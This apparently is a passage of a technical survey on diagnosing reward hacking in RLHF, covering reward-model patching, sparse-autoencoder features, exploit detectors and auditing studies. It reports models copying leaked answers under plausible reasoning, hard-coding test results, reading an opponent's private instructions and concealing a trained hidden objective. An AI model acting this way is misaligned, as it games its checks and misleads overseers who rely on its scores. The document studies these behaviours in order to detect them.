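Suppose a feature named "many headings" has an $\omega$ of 0.2, and its average activity rises from 1 to 3. It then contributes 0.4 to the reward gain. But deleting the headings might lower the reward by more or less than 0.4, because each feature's activity depends on the whole text. Headings may also activate a feature named "thorough", and the headings feature may respond partly to length.

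*IR³* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) uses this kind of account to look for features that a policy exploits. The method starts with a small set of answers known to have earned undeserved reward, and flags features that contribute far more to the score on those answers than they usually do. Detectors based on the flagged features separated exploitative answers from ordinary ones better than a threshold on the proxy reward did. However, the method trains its own reward model, rather than using the original, to tell the trained policy's answers from the starting policy's. A habit that merely spread alongside a rewarded feature may therefore also receive a positive $\omega$.

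### Patching one component in both directions

Activation patching measures a component's effect by changing its output. Suppose the preferred answer to the question about the dog says that ibuprofen is poisonous and scores 2.0, while the rejected answer says that half a tablet is fine and scores 0. A researcher runs the reward model on both answers and records the output of one component. The researcher can then patch in either direction:

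1. **Noising.** Run the model on the preferred answer, but replace the component's output with the one from the rejected answer. Later layers continue from there. The score falls from 2.0 to 1.7, so the effect is 0.3.
2. **Denoising.** Run the model on the rejected answer, but insert the component's output from the preferred answer. The score rises from 0 to 1.5, so the effect is 1.5.

The two effects differ because another component in this invented example also detects the dangerous advice, and either one is nearly enough on its own. Removing one lowers the score only slightly while the other still works, but restoring one recovers most of the score.

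A researcher can set a component of the reward model to exactly the value it had on the other answer, whereas someone editing the text may change other features by accident.

### Large contributions with little effect

A component's contribution measures only what it adds directly to the final state, while patching the component also measures what later layers do with its output. An early component can therefore have a small contribution but a large effect when patched.

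Nadaf compared the two measures in Skywork and ArmoRM, two open reward models with 8 billion parameters. Across about 695 preference pairs per model, the contributions looked very consistent. On helpfulness, safety and correctness, the last MLP was among the ten largest contributors in at least 192 of 200 pairs for each model. The patching experiment was much smaller. It used one pair for each of the three qualities and applied noising to all 64 components in turn. These are the rank correlations between the size of a component's contribution and the size of its effect:

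| Pair | Skywork | ArmoRM |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | −0.445 | −0.282 |
| Correctness | −0.255 | 0.125 |
| Safety | −0.067 | 0.075 |
| Average | −0.256 | −0.027 |

On the Skywork helpfulness pair, the last three MLPs had the largest contributions, but patching them had almost no effect. Patching the first two MLPs had the largest effects, at 30.3 and 11.5 points.

Nadaf's explanation is redundancy, meaning other components make up for a missing late MLP. That cannot be true of the last MLP, because only the rescaling and the weights come after it. A likelier explanation is that the patching code copies outputs only at token positions that exist in both texts. If the preferred answer is longer, the patch never reaches its last token, which is the only place where the last MLP can affect the score. The 30-point effect is suspicious too, since preferred and rejected answers in the helpfulness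 set differed by only 6.4 points on average. Early layers mostly encode which word is at each position, so swapping their outputs between two different texts probably scrambles the input.

The six correlations are therefore weak evidence of how much contributions and effects differ in general. The equation is a better reason for caution because it leaves out any effect a component has through later layers. A claim such as "the reward for safety comes from the last three MLPs" identifies where the model adds up the score, but not which components made the safe answer score higher.

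Patching all 64 components took about 30 minutes per pair on one graphics processor, compared with 10 seconds for the contributions. Attribution patching is a faster approximation:

$$\text{effect} \approx (a' - a)^\top \frac{\partial r}{\partial a},$$

where $a$ is the component's output and $a'$ is the value to insert. The derivative shows how sensitive the score is to small changes in that output, including changes that act through later layers. One backward pass through the network gives the derivatives for all components at once. The approximation gets worse as the inserted value moves further from the original.

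Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, provide better evidence on the gap between observation and intervention, though from ordinary language models. Researchers often select SAE features whose activity correlates with some behaviour, then switch them off to change that behaviour. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025), for example, classes features as positive or negative by their correlation with human preferences. Guo and colleagues switched off single features in four combinations of model and SAE. Where this had any effect, predictions from derivatives had the right sign in 91–97% of cases, compared with only 17–35% for predictions from a regression on the feature's activity.

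In one example, the model completed "In Turkey, people commonly speak" with "Turkish" 34.9% of the time. Switching off the feature that a standard method ranked first hardly changed this rate, while switching off the one ranked 23rd raised it to 40.3%. Guo and colleagues prove that noise is not the only cause of such mismatches. Ordinary prompts move a network's states only in certain directions, and an intervention can move them in others, so two networks can behave identically on every observed prompt and still respond in opposite ways to the same intervention.

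### Components that hide behind backups

*The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidvanathan and colleagues) proves that denoising measures a component's pure indirect effect, while noising, the more common choice, measures that effect plus the interaction. In the dog example, the interaction is 2.0 − 1.5 − 1.7 + 0 = −1.2, and adding it to the denoising effect of 1.5 gives the noising effect of 0.3. Denoising leaves the rest of the network as it was on the rejected answer, so the component acts without the other components' contribution. The effect measured by noising depends on the other components because they stay as they were on the preferred answer.

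They examined GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model. Researchers have closely studied its 144 attention heads, which are the separate units within its attention blocks. The task is to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with the right name. One head had the largest pure indirect effect, 2.58, but an interaction of −2.28, so noising gave it an effect of only 0.29 and ranked it twelfth. Four backup heads that do similar work ranked between 4th and 12th by pure indirect effect, but between 15th and 128th by noising.

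Denoising misses other heads, including some that detect that a name occurs twice. Their output is useful only if later heads act on it. Inserting it into an otherwise unchanged run on a sentence with no repeated name has almost no effect. All nine of these heads ranked in the top 26 under noising, but only one did under denoising.

Even using both directions together can't show which components back each other up. Three of the four backup heads had about the same effect whether or not the main heads were working. Another head had only a small interaction of its own, but its effect rose from 0.05 to 0.31 when the researchers disabled the main heads. Finding such cases requires disabling components in groups.

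Noising and denoising disagreed most when the two inputs were very different:

| Task | Difference between the inputs | Model | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching a verb to its subject | One word, singular or plural | GPT-2 small | 0.996 |
| Completing a sentence with a name | The names swap places | GPT-2 small | 0.919 |
| Completing a sentence with a name | New names, none repeated | GPT-2 small | 0.509 |
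| Completing a sentence with a name | New names, none repeated | GPT-2 medium | 0.15 |
| Completing a date range | A substantially different prompt | GPT-2 XL | 0.10 |

Close inputs help because the component and everything around it change only a little, which is also why interaction should matter less early in training.

A preferred answer and a rejected answer from ordinary preference data usually differ in wording, length, facts and layout, so their tokens do not line up and patching between them is likely to involve large interactions. A better pair differs only in one short phrase of the same length, such as "is poisonous to dogs" and "is harmless to dogs". The developer should patch in both directions and report both effects.

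Close pairs also have a drawback, because patching can only reveal components whose output differs between the two inputs. Under noising, a head that detects repetition ranked second with the more different sentences but fell outside the top 26 when the names merely swapped places, probably because both versions still contained a repeated name. A developer studying headings therefore needs pairs in which the headings change, and several kinds of pair if other features might affect how the model responds to headings.

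### Features that respond to formatting

*SteerRM* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) used close pairs of answers to find SAE features that respond to formatting. A language model wrote 500 answers with Markdown (the markup for headings, bold type and lists) and then removed only the markup. The researchers compared each feature's activity on the two versions and kept the ten whose activity rose most strongly and consistently with markup. Most of the highest-ranked candidates were in layers 1 to 3, and one responded to the asterisks that mark bold type.

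The researchers then switched off the ten features in six reward models and tested them on RM-Bench, a benchmark that pairs right and wrong answers in different styles. Accuracy rose by an average of 7.3 percentage points when the wrong answer had the better formatting, and fell by 5.1 points when the right answer did. It fell by about one point when both had the same style. We would expect this pattern if the features carried part of the reward for formatting.

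Sun and colleagues' results show that the method reduces differences based on formatting, though they write that it eliminates them. If style no longer mattered, accuracy would be the same whichever of the two answers was better formatted. Averaged over the six models, the accuracy gap between the two cases shrank from about 42 points to 30. Some of the remaining gap may come from length, which the benchmark's styles also vary.

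The SAEs may also have distorted the scores. They were made for the language model on which the reward models were built, and they reproduced the reward models' states poorly above layer 9. Even in the lower layers, replacing a state with the SAE's approximation changed the score by 0.65 to 1.14 points on average. To isolate a feature's effect, a developer should compare the score with that feature turned off to the score from a run that uses the approximation with every feature on.

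Features can also matter differently in different models. Switching off the features found in one reward model cut another model's accuracy from 91.9% to 54.2% on pairs where the right answer had the better formatting, and from 66.5% to 60.0% overall.

*Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* uses a less selective method, fixing individual neurons at their median values if their activity correlated with length, bold type or other suspected features. In mediation terms, this estimates a controlled direct effect with the neurons as the mediator. When the shorter answer was better, fixing the neurons raised the accuracy of the reward model FsfairX only from 77.9% to 78.0%, while subtracting a penalty for length raised it to 85.1%. The neurons' activity correlated with length, but fixing them removed very little of length's effect on the score. This fits the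 finding of Guo and colleagues that correlation is a poor guide to which features an intervention should target.

### Describing what the raters preferred

A reward model learns its preferences from data, so a developer can also look for spurious features in that data. In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) applied SAEs to seven preference datasets without looking inside a reward model. They converted each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and subtracted one embedding from the other in each pair. An SAE then expressed each difference in terms of 32 features, with about four active per pair. A language model named each feature from five pairs, and the researchers dropped names that did not fit the feature's activity on 300 other pairs.

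To see which features predicted people's choices, they fitted

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \sigma(\alpha + \beta_j z_j + \gamma\,\ell),$$

where $z_j$ shows how much more of feature $j$ answer $A$ has than answer $B$, and $\ell$ is the difference in word count. Some of the features they found, with the change in how often people chose an answer that had them:

| Dataset | Feature | Change in win rate |
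|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | Headings, lists and bold type | +19% |
| Chatbot Arena | Refuses the request | −31% |
| HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14% |
| Reddit | Informal language or slang | +7% |
| Community Alignment | Emphasizes sustainability | −34% |

People who rated the Community Alignment data tended to reject answers that mentioned sustainability. Movva and colleagues read the pairs and found that the topic was usually irrelevant to the question, so the raters may not have disliked environmentalism itself. A reward model trained on these pairs could still learn to penalize the topic where it is relevant. Preferences also conflicted between datasets. Jokes helped an answer on Reddit and Chatbot Arena but hurt it in HH-RLHF, so combining datasets can train a reward model on conflicting preferences.

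The features captured about 67% of a trained reward model's improvement over chance in predicting people's choices, leaving the rest of what it had learned undescribed. The researchers removed questions with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics, because embeddings are unlikely to show whether an answer is correct. The method therefore can't compare the influence of correctness with that of style.

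The regression controls for length but not for other differences between answers, and Movva and colleagues say that the features may not have caused people's choices. However, they tested one feature by intervention. In many Chatbot Arena pairs, people preferred an answer that complied with a harmful request over one that refused. They reversed the labels on the 1,000 pairs where this feature was strongest and trained a new reward model. Its accuracy on safety questions rose from 8.9% to 46.2% (guessing would give 25%), and its other abilities did not measurably decline. The original labels had therefore taught the first reward model to favour unsafe answers.

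### When to trust a rewritten answer instead

Internal evidence is most useful for suggesting features to test. *Interpreting Preference Models w/ Sparse Autoencoders* describes an early example. Researchers trained SAEs on a 7-billion-parameter reward model and used the features that affected its score to write a "jailbreak" answer by hand. Scoring such an answer tests the interpretation directly. But this kind of search can miss a shortcut because, as *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks* (2026) points out, an SAE may have no feature for the concept involved.

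Names for internal features and directions can also be wrong. Nadaf derived directions for six concepts from contrasting answers, added each one to Skywork's internal state and recorded the score. All six raised it, including confidence and hedging, which are near opposites. The directions probably also captured something else the example answers had in common. In paired texts, Skywork scored confident versions lower than hedged ones. It also penalized longer answers and flattery, although the directions for verbosity and agreement had raised the score. There were only two or three pairs for each of these features, too few to settle the matter, but the conflict is a reason to test more.

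Patching activations or adding directions to them can also put a reward model into states that no text would produce. A large effect in such a state may be irrelevant to training, because a policy can change its reward only by writing different answers. If a patch and a well-controlled rewrite give different results for a feature, the rewrite is therefore better evidence of how much reward the policy could gain from that feature.

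## Looking inside the trained policy

Studying a reward model can reveal which features would raise an answer's score, but not which of them the policy learned to use. To find that out, a developer can compare the policy's internal states before and after training. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) break these states into features that people can name, so the comparison could produce a list of features that training strengthened, weakened or added. This only works if each feature means the same thing in both versions of the policy.

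### One dictionary for both policies

Comparing the features of two SAEs, one trained on the old policy and one on the new, fails to show what RLHF changed because an SAE's features depend partly on chance. Training starts from random numbers, so feature 512 in one SAE has no connection with feature 512 in another. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs on the same model and data, changed only the random starting point, and paired each feature with its closest counterpart. In SAEs with 131,000 features trained on Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the features had a close match. When they trained nine SAEs on a much smaller model, about 35% of the features in any one SAE appeared in none of the other eight. Many unmatched features were easy to interpret, so they can't be dismissed as noise.

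Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) found in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* that features which reappear from one SAE to the next carry most of the information that matters for the network's predictions. The others mostly respond to rare surface patterns in the text, so comparing SAEs to find formatting tricks can be misleading. If the new policy's SAE happened to include a feature for an unusual kind of bullet point and the old policy's SAE did not, RLHF would seem to have taught the policy a habit it already had.

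The solution is to fit a single dictionary to both the old and new models, for example with a crosscoder. Each crosscoder feature has one activation for a given token but a separate direction in each model. *Understanding On-Policy Distillation* (2026) compares the lengths of these directions. If the lengths are equal, the feature belongs equally to both models. If the direction in the old model has a length close to zero, the feature is specific to the new model.

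Crosscoders can overcount or undercount the features unique to one model. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (2025) shows that a common training penalty made concepts present in both versions of a small Gemma model look unique to the chat version. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) notes that standard crosscoders favour shared features and so miss some that exist in only one model.

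### Fixed-SAE Track

Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, use a simpler design called Fixed-SAE Track. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small open model, on mathematics problems and saved a copy every 50 steps, from step 0 to step 600. They then trained one SAE on the pooled internal states of all 13 copies and froze it, so each feature stands for the same direction in every copy. A feature's drift is its average activity at step 600 minus its average activity at step 0. They measured activity at the last token of the prompt, just before the model starts its answer.

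Only about ten of the 12,288 features changed substantially. The changes were largest near the output, with a maximum drift of 0.060 in layer 27 of 28 and 0.013 in layer 6. Features that grew responded to arithmetic operators, the markup around formulas, paragraph breaks and the start of a new step. Features that shrank responded to units, connecting phrases and the things named in the problem.

One feature for paragraph breaks had a correlation of 0.93 with reward over the run, but this is weak evidence that paragraph breaks earned reward. Reward rose during training, so anything else that grew steadily would also correlate with it, including by-products of other changes (bold type, for example, can spread along with headings). The reward in this experiment depended only on a correct number in the required wrapper (an answer tag or a box), so paragraph breaks could have helped only indirectly.

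The list of changed features also depends on the training run and on the SAE. When the researchers switched to another training algorithm, the most suppressed features overlapped fairly well with the original ones (0.61 on a scale from 0 to 1), but the most amplified features overlapped much less (0.28). The SAE left about 52% of the variance in the model's states unexplained, so the list omits any changes in that part.

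### Strict and lenient grading

To separate better reasoning from better presentation, Du and colleagues graded every answer twice. Strict accuracy requires the right number inside the tag, as the reward did. Lenient accuracy doesn't require the tag and, if necessary, takes the last number in the text. In one example, the old and the trained model both got the right answer, 7, but only the trained model put it in the tag, so it scored higher than the old model only under strict grading.

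These are the results, with 95% intervals in brackets. The last row is for the old model with some of its internal features artificially strengthened, an intervention called steering.

| | Strict accuracy | Lenient accuracy | Answers with a wrapper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 5.0% (2.3–10.5) | 27.5% (20.3–36.1) | 9.2% |
| Trained model | 17.5% (11.7–25.3) | 30.8% (23.3–39.6) | 53.3% |
| Old model with steering | 19.2% (13.1–27.1) | 33.3% (25.5–42.2) | 60.0% |

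Training more than tripled strict accuracy, while lenient accuracy rose by only 3.3 points, well within the margin of error. If right and wrong answers are equally likely to have a wrapper, strict accuracy equals lenient accuracy times the share of answers with a wrapper, which allows a simple mediation analysis. This formula estimates strict accuracy at 2.5% for the old model and 16.4% for the trained one. Combining the old model's lenient accuracy with the trained model's wrapper rate gives 27.5% × 53.3%, or 14.7%. The wrapper alone accounts for about 12 of the 14 points gained in the estimate, or 87%. Better answers alone account for 0.3 points, and the interaction for 1.5. The split is approximate because the old model's actual strict accuracy was 5.0%, not 2.5%.

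Longer training had a larger effect. After the first run levelled off, the researchers continued for 2,000 steps at a constant learning rate, and lenient accuracy reached 40.8%, compared with 30.0% for the old model in the same test. By then 98.3% of answers had a wrapper, so strict accuracy was also 40.8%. A developer who tracked only the strict score would have seen an eightfold rise, although the share of problems solved rose by about a third. Even the smaller gain is uncertain, because the percentages in both tests fit a set of 120 problems. If the set was that size, the gain is 13 problems, which is just short of statistical significance in a simple comparison.

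The untrained model could already do much of what training added. The researchers found 29 school mathematics problems that a related model got wrong before training and right afterwards. The untrained version solved all 29 when given 64 attempts at each. In another comparison, adding a few worked examples to the prompt raised the untrained model's accuracy on school problems from 39.6% to 74.8%, almost the same as training did (76.0%). On harder competition problems, the examples raised accuracy only from 36.0% to 45.2%, while training raised it to 61.4%. Prompting with examples needs no access to the model's internals, so it is worth trying before any of the methods in this section.

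Lenient grading requires an answer key, which open-ended requests don't have. The nearest equivalent in RLHF is to strip the formatting from old and new answers before a trusted judge compares them. This also removes formatting that helps readers, so the developer also needs a comparison with the formatting intact.

### Steering and ablation

The drift measurements only show which features changed. To test whether the amplified features could produce the gain, Du and colleagues steered the old model by adding those features' directions to its internal state at layer 27:

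$$x' = x + \alpha \sum_{f \in S} d_f,$$

where $x$ is the state, $S$ is the set of amplified features, $d_f$ is the direction of feature $f$ and $\alpha$ is the strength. At a strength of 10, the untrained model slightly outscored the trained one on strict accuracy, as the table shows. At 20, it got nothing right. Random directions did not produce the same peak. The paper's abstract puts the recovered share of the gain at around 80%, whereas these strict scores imply 114%. The intervals are wide enough for either.

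Steering shows that strengthening these features is enough to produce a gain of this size, but not that training produced the gain that way. A short program that found the final number in each answer and put it in a tag would raise the old model's strict accuracy to about 27.5%, which is more than the first training run achieved. That result would not show that training had taught the model to run such a program.

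Ablation tests whether the features are also necessary. The researcher removes them from the trained model and checks whether the gain disappears. Du and colleagues ablated different features from the ones they had used for steering. Removing a set of features linked to arithmetic cut lenient accuracy on school problems from 35.8% to 24.2%, while removing a separate set of formatting features changed accuracy by less than one point. But adding the arithmetic features to the old model recovered only about 6 of the 34 points that training had gained in that comparison.

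The paper therefore has evidence that one set of features is sufficient and that another is necessary. The evidence of necessity is also limited, because the researchers report the arithmetic ablation only for trained models. If the model relied on the same features just as heavily before training, those features explain how it does arithmetic but not why training helped.

The missing experiment is to remove the steered features from the trained model and grade its answers both strictly and leniently. If strict accuracy fell to its old level while lenient accuracy held, the trained model would depend on those features for how it presents its answers. If neither accuracy changed, the result would be harder to interpret, because other parts of the network can compensate for the removed features.

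All the clean causal results come from the model with 1.5 billion parameters. Similar formatting features grew in the models with 3 and 7 billion, but ablations there were inconclusive. The reward also depended unusually heavily on formatting. It required a wrapper that the old model wrote in only 9% of its answers, so learning to write the wrapper was the easiest way to increase the reward. When a reward model scores open-ended answers, a policy can increase its score in many smaller and less obvious ways, and a list of ten features may not cover them.

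### Reconstructing the reward from behaviour

Drift measures how much a feature changed, but not how much reward the change earned. Beigi and colleagues try to recover the reward from the policy's behaviour. Their method, IR³, relies on the fact that the optimal policy under a KL penalty multiplies each answer's starting probability by a factor that grows with its reward. Turning that formula around gives

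$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + c(x),$$

where $c(x)$ is an unknown constant for each prompt. Suppose training made one answer four times as likely and left another answer to the same prompt as likely as before. With $\beta = 1$, the first must have earned log 4, or about 1.4, more reward. Because of the unknown constant, the method can't compare the rewards of answers to different prompts.

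Anyone with both sets of weights can compute these probabilities directly, but IR³ needs only samples. A small network receives one answer from the trained policy and four from the starting policy, and learns to pick out the trained policy's answer. Its score for each answer estimates the reward, up to scale.

To check the method, Beigi and colleagues trained policies on five known reward models and compared the real scores with the reconstructed ones. The rank correlations were between 0.81 and 0.89, and the two scores agreed on which of two answers was better 84–88% of the time. In a second check, they trained a fresh policy on the reconstructed reward and had GPT-4 compare its answers with those of the original trained policy, so that 50% would mean no difference:

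| Policy | Wins against the original trained policy |
|---|---|
| Starting policy | 18.2% |
| Trained to imitate the original's answers | 38.5% |
| Trained on the reconstructed reward | 48.1% |
| Trained with DPO, which needs no separate reward model | 49.6% |

IR³ produces a separate reward that researchers can analyse, which DPO does not, although DPO copies the behaviour slightly better. An SAE then splits that reward into features. In a policy known to write too much, IR³ flagged 22 features, which the researchers grouped into elaboration, restatement, needless caveats and list-like padding. Scoring answers by these features' contributions ranked a random exploitative answer above a random ordinary one 88% of the time, compared with 79% for length and 68% for the proxy reward.

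The method needs roughly 100 to 500 labelled examples of the exploit, so it is better at explaining a known shortcut than at finding an unexpected one. A high overall correlation can also hide a mistake about a single feature. For example, the method might conclude that bold type was rewarded when it spread only because it appeared alongside headings. The checks compared whole scores, so they would probably have missed this mistake. Where the original reward model is available, deleting the bold type and rescoring the answer would show whether bold type itself raises the score.

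### Gradient fingerprints

Another method labels individual answers as honest solutions or exploits. *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints* (Wang, Pham and colleagues, 2026) studied models that write out their reasoning before answering questions with checkable answers. Such a model can copy a leaked answer and still write plausible reasoning, so reading that reasoning may not reveal the shortcut.

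For each answer, the researchers compute a gradient, the direction to move the model's weights to make that answer more likely. They compute it for small add-on modules in the five layers that change the internal state most, then compress the result into 1,024 numbers, which they call a fingerprint. A standard clustering algorithm sorts the fingerprints into two groups. The researchers then give a strong language model the 16 answers nearest the centre of each group and have it choose which group looks more honest.

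The tests covered three kinds of task and used two methods to determine which answers were exploits. For mathematics and programming, the researchers had hidden the correct answer in the prompt. In the mathematics problems, it appeared as a problem number. They then replaced it with a wrong answer. If the model still answered correctly, they labelled its original answer honest, and if it now failed, they labelled the original an exploit. Such a failure shows that the hint influenced the model, but not that the model couldn't have solved the problem without one. The third task was multiple-choice logic, where a model can guess the answer, so GPT-5 judged whether the reasoning was sound. Under this method, a model that made an honest mistake in its reasoning but still picked the right option also counted as exploiting the reward.

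One baseline was a language model that read the reasoning and looked for signs of cheating. The other, TRACE, cuts the reasoning short at several points and forces an answer, on the theory that a model using a shortcut has its answer early. The table gives approximate F1 scores, which combine the share of flags that are correct with the share of true cases found. The mathematics scores come from early in training.

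| Task | Gradient fingerprints | TRACE | Reading the reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0.77 | at most 0.53 | at most 0.43 |
| Programming | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Logic | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.4 |

Clustering the model's internal states instead of its gradients scored 0.65 on mathematics, so the gradients seem to add information. By step 20, when more than 90% of the mathematics answers were exploits, the gradient fingerprints' score had fallen to 0.16. The clustering tends to form groups of similar size, but by then exploits far outnumbered other answers.

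The F1 scores are hard to interpret because the paper doesn't specify whether they treat honest answers or exploits as the target. One of its tables lists 261 honest mathematics answers and 109 exploits at step 5. If honest answers are the target, calling every answer honest would score 0.83, more than the fingerprints did. If exploits are the target, the same problem arises in logic. The table for step 5 lists 226 exploits and 32 honest answers there, so calling every answer an exploit would score 0.93.

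The make-up of the clusters is better evidence. On mathematics at step 10, 82% of the answers in the "honest" cluster passed the hint-swapping test, compared with 34% in the other. On programming at step 150, the figures were 55% and 9%. The fingerprints do carry information about exploits, but the cluster labels can greatly overstate how many answers are honest. In the programming case, the language model judged every answer it read from the "honest" cluster to be honest, although 45% of the cluster failed the test. When a developer already suspects a particular hint, swapping it is simpler and more reliable than clustering.

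### Auditing a model with a hidden objective

The researchers who tried all these methods knew what they were looking for. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues set up a blind test. They trained a model to exploit the biases of reward models and to conceal that aim, then asked teams of researchers to find out what was wrong with it. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) report in *AuditBench* that three of the four teams succeeded.

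People can play such a game only once, so Anthropic repeated it with AI agents. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports a success rate of 13% for a single agent and 42% when another agent pooled the findings of many. Single agents tended to fixate on their first idea. Interpretability tools and a search through the training data were key to winning. In one run, the agent examined the model's internals, guessed that the model recommended bottled water too often, and confirmed this by other means. The researchers had developed the agents on the same game, so the agents may succeed less often on a new case.

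Internal tools did less well in a broader test. Sheshadri and colleagues built 56 models with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour and gave an AI investigator one extra tool at a time. With chat alone, it identified 35.5% of the behaviours. The best tools, which used a second model to generate many varied prompts, raised this to 52–58%, while SAEs gave little benefit overall. For some models that secretly opposed AI regulation, SAEs raised the investigator's success from 1 run in 16 to 8, but two of the prompting tools reached 15. Another group of models cheated on programming tasks by hard-coding the expected test results. The SAE revealed a relevant feature, for the input and output formats of programming contests, but the investigator kept asking general questions about code and missed the cheating.

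Both studies used behaviours that researchers had implanted, which may leave clearer internal traces than habits that emerge from ordinary RLHF. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) tested internal tools on behaviour that arose naturally. One model misread a function with parameters named "max" and "min" in 26 of 30 attempts, but in only 1 of 30 after the researchers renamed them "a" and "b". Another model had to predict whether such an edit would change the behaviour. Its predictions were no better with SAEs or two other tools for reading internal states than with the conversation alone.

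The tools usually detected both the suspected cause and the behaviour, but almost never whether one led to the other. The tool that describes internal states in plain English produced an explicit causal statement for only 0.6% of the edits that did change the behaviour. This result is evidence against inferring from a list of active features, however plausible, that a policy gained its reward through them. It doesn't count against steering or ablation, because Karvonen and colleagues allowed the predictor only to read the model's states.

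## Removing the suspected shortcut and testing again

The most direct way to measure how much a policy gained from a shortcut is to retrain it without the shortcut and see how much of the gain remains. Editing a finished policy's answers shows what its score depends on, but retraining also lets the policy adapt. In the earlier mediation example, cutting the new policy's answers back to their old length lowered the reward by 0.7. A policy that was not rewarded for length during training might score only 0.4 below the new policy, because it would have learned other ways to raise its score.

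This comparison takes a lot of computing time. In *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) needed 6.5 hours to train a reward model for mathematics and another 26.1 hours to train a policy on it, using eight graphics processors. Results vary from run to run, so the comparison needs several runs. Three with the shortcut and three without, each with its own reward model, would take about eight days on the same machine, even for models with only 7 billion parameters. It therefore makes sense to retrain only after quicker tests have pointed to a particular feature.

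### Planting a shortcut on purpose

Researchers can study a shortcut most cleanly when they can add it to a task and remove it. Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, did this with text games such as Wordle and Tower of Hanoi. They gave the model access to a simulated file system during the game and planted shortcuts in that file system. A program flags every use of a shortcut, so nobody has to judge whether the model cheated.

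| Planted shortcut | What the model has to do | Average hack rate |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden solution | Open a file that contains the answer | 12.7% |
| Logical bug | Exploit an error in the game's code | 34.8% |
| Opponent's prompt | Read the other player's private instructions | 17.5% |
| Opponent's input | Insert text into what the other player sees | 3.8% |

The experiment covered 12 models and 21 games, with five series of three games each. The hack rate, the share of series in which a model used the shortcut at least once, averaged 17.2% and ranged from 8.5% to 28.5% across models. A model's rate for one shortcut did not reliably predict its rate for another. For example, GLM-5.1 read its opponent's instructions in 60% of series but opened the hidden solution in only 10%. In a separate experiment with five models, explicitly banning hacks made them less frequent but did not eliminate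 them.

A flag shows that a model used the shortcut, but not that it won because of the shortcut. Opening the solution file reliably raised the win rate, while exploiting some of the bugs raised it only a little. The standard prompts also did not forbid opening other files, so a model may sometimes have opened one while exploring rather than to win.

Roth and colleagues also report a hack-free win rate, the share of games a model won among those in which it used no shortcut. This rate can overstate how often the model would have won if the shortcut had not existed, because models hacked more often when the games were harder. Suppose a model plays 50 easy games and 50 hard ones, and would win 80% of the easy games and 20% of the hard ones by honest play. It opens the solution file in 30 of the hard games and wins them all. It then wins 40 easy games and 34 hard ones, or 74% overall. Its hack-free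 win rate is 44 out of 70, or 63%, because the calculation excludes most of the hard games. Without the file it would have won only 50%. The shortcut therefore raised its win rate by 24 points, but subtracting the hack-free rate from the overall rate gives only 11.

Getting the right figure requires running the same games with the file removed. Roth and colleagues tested finished models without retraining any, but the same design could be applied to training. A developer could train one copy of a policy with the planted file and another without it, then test both with the file removed. The difference in their results would show whether the shortcut had also kept the first copy from learning to play.

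### Six shortcuts that spread and two that did not

*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* makes this kind of comparison with training runs. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on general instructions (the VerInstruct dataset) and on health questions (HealthBench). A language-model judge scored each answer against a rubric, which is a written list of requirements. In the clean runs, this score $J$ was the whole reward. In the other runs, a second judge looked for one particular feature and added a bonus:

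$$r = J + 0.5\,b,$$

where $b$ is 1 if the answer has the feature and 0 if it does not. The researchers could therefore follow the reward with and without the bonus throughout each run. "Clean" means only that they had added no bonus, since the first judge has biases of its own.

The researchers tested four features on each dataset: particular words, friendly closing phrases, praise of the answer itself and a rigid layout. Six of the eight combinations led to reward hacking, in which the total reward rose while the clean score levelled off or fell. Friendly closings did not become more common on VerInstruct, nor did the rigid layout on HealthBench. They suggest that the policy produced these features too rarely in those two cases to receive the bonus often.

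The test scores below come from separate benchmarks for instruction following and health. Before training, the policy scored 31.7 on the first and 42.8 on the second.

| Training data | Feature with a bonus | Onset, in training steps (range) | Test score |
|---|---|---|---|
| VerInstruct | None | – | 33.3 |
| VerInstruct | Words such as "empower" | 116 (115–161) | 27.3 |
| VerInstruct | Three-part layout | 301 (301–443) | 27.3 |
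| VerInstruct | Self-praise | 478 (478–492) | 23.7 |
| HealthBench | None | – | 47.4 |
| HealthBench | Friendly closings | 68 (68–79) | 43.2 |
| HealthBench | Phrases such as "feel free" | 91 (91–95) | 44.4 |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | 460 (460–466) | 36.1 |

The clean runs change the interpretation of some of these results. With a bonus for "feel free", the policy's health score rose from 42.8 to 44.4, which looks like a modest success if you only compare scores before and after training. Without the bonus, the score reached 47.4, so the shortcut kept the policy from gaining about 3 of the 4.6 points it could have gained.

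A general chat benchmark would not have revealed the worst case on VerInstruct. On Arena-Hard, where a language model compares answers, the self-praising policy scored 10.5 and the clean policy scored 8.5. The researchers suspect the benchmark's judge favored some of the same habits that the bonus encouraged.

Self-praise spread much later than the other features. This fits the covariance rule for forecasting which features spread. In the first 60 steps, before any shortcut had taken hold, the odds of finding self-praise in successful answers were about 0.55 times the odds in unsuccessful ones on both datasets. For the other four cases, the ratio was between 0.86 and 1.09. Answers containing self-praise tended to be worse, so the reward for quality initially worked against the bonus.

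### Dating the onset

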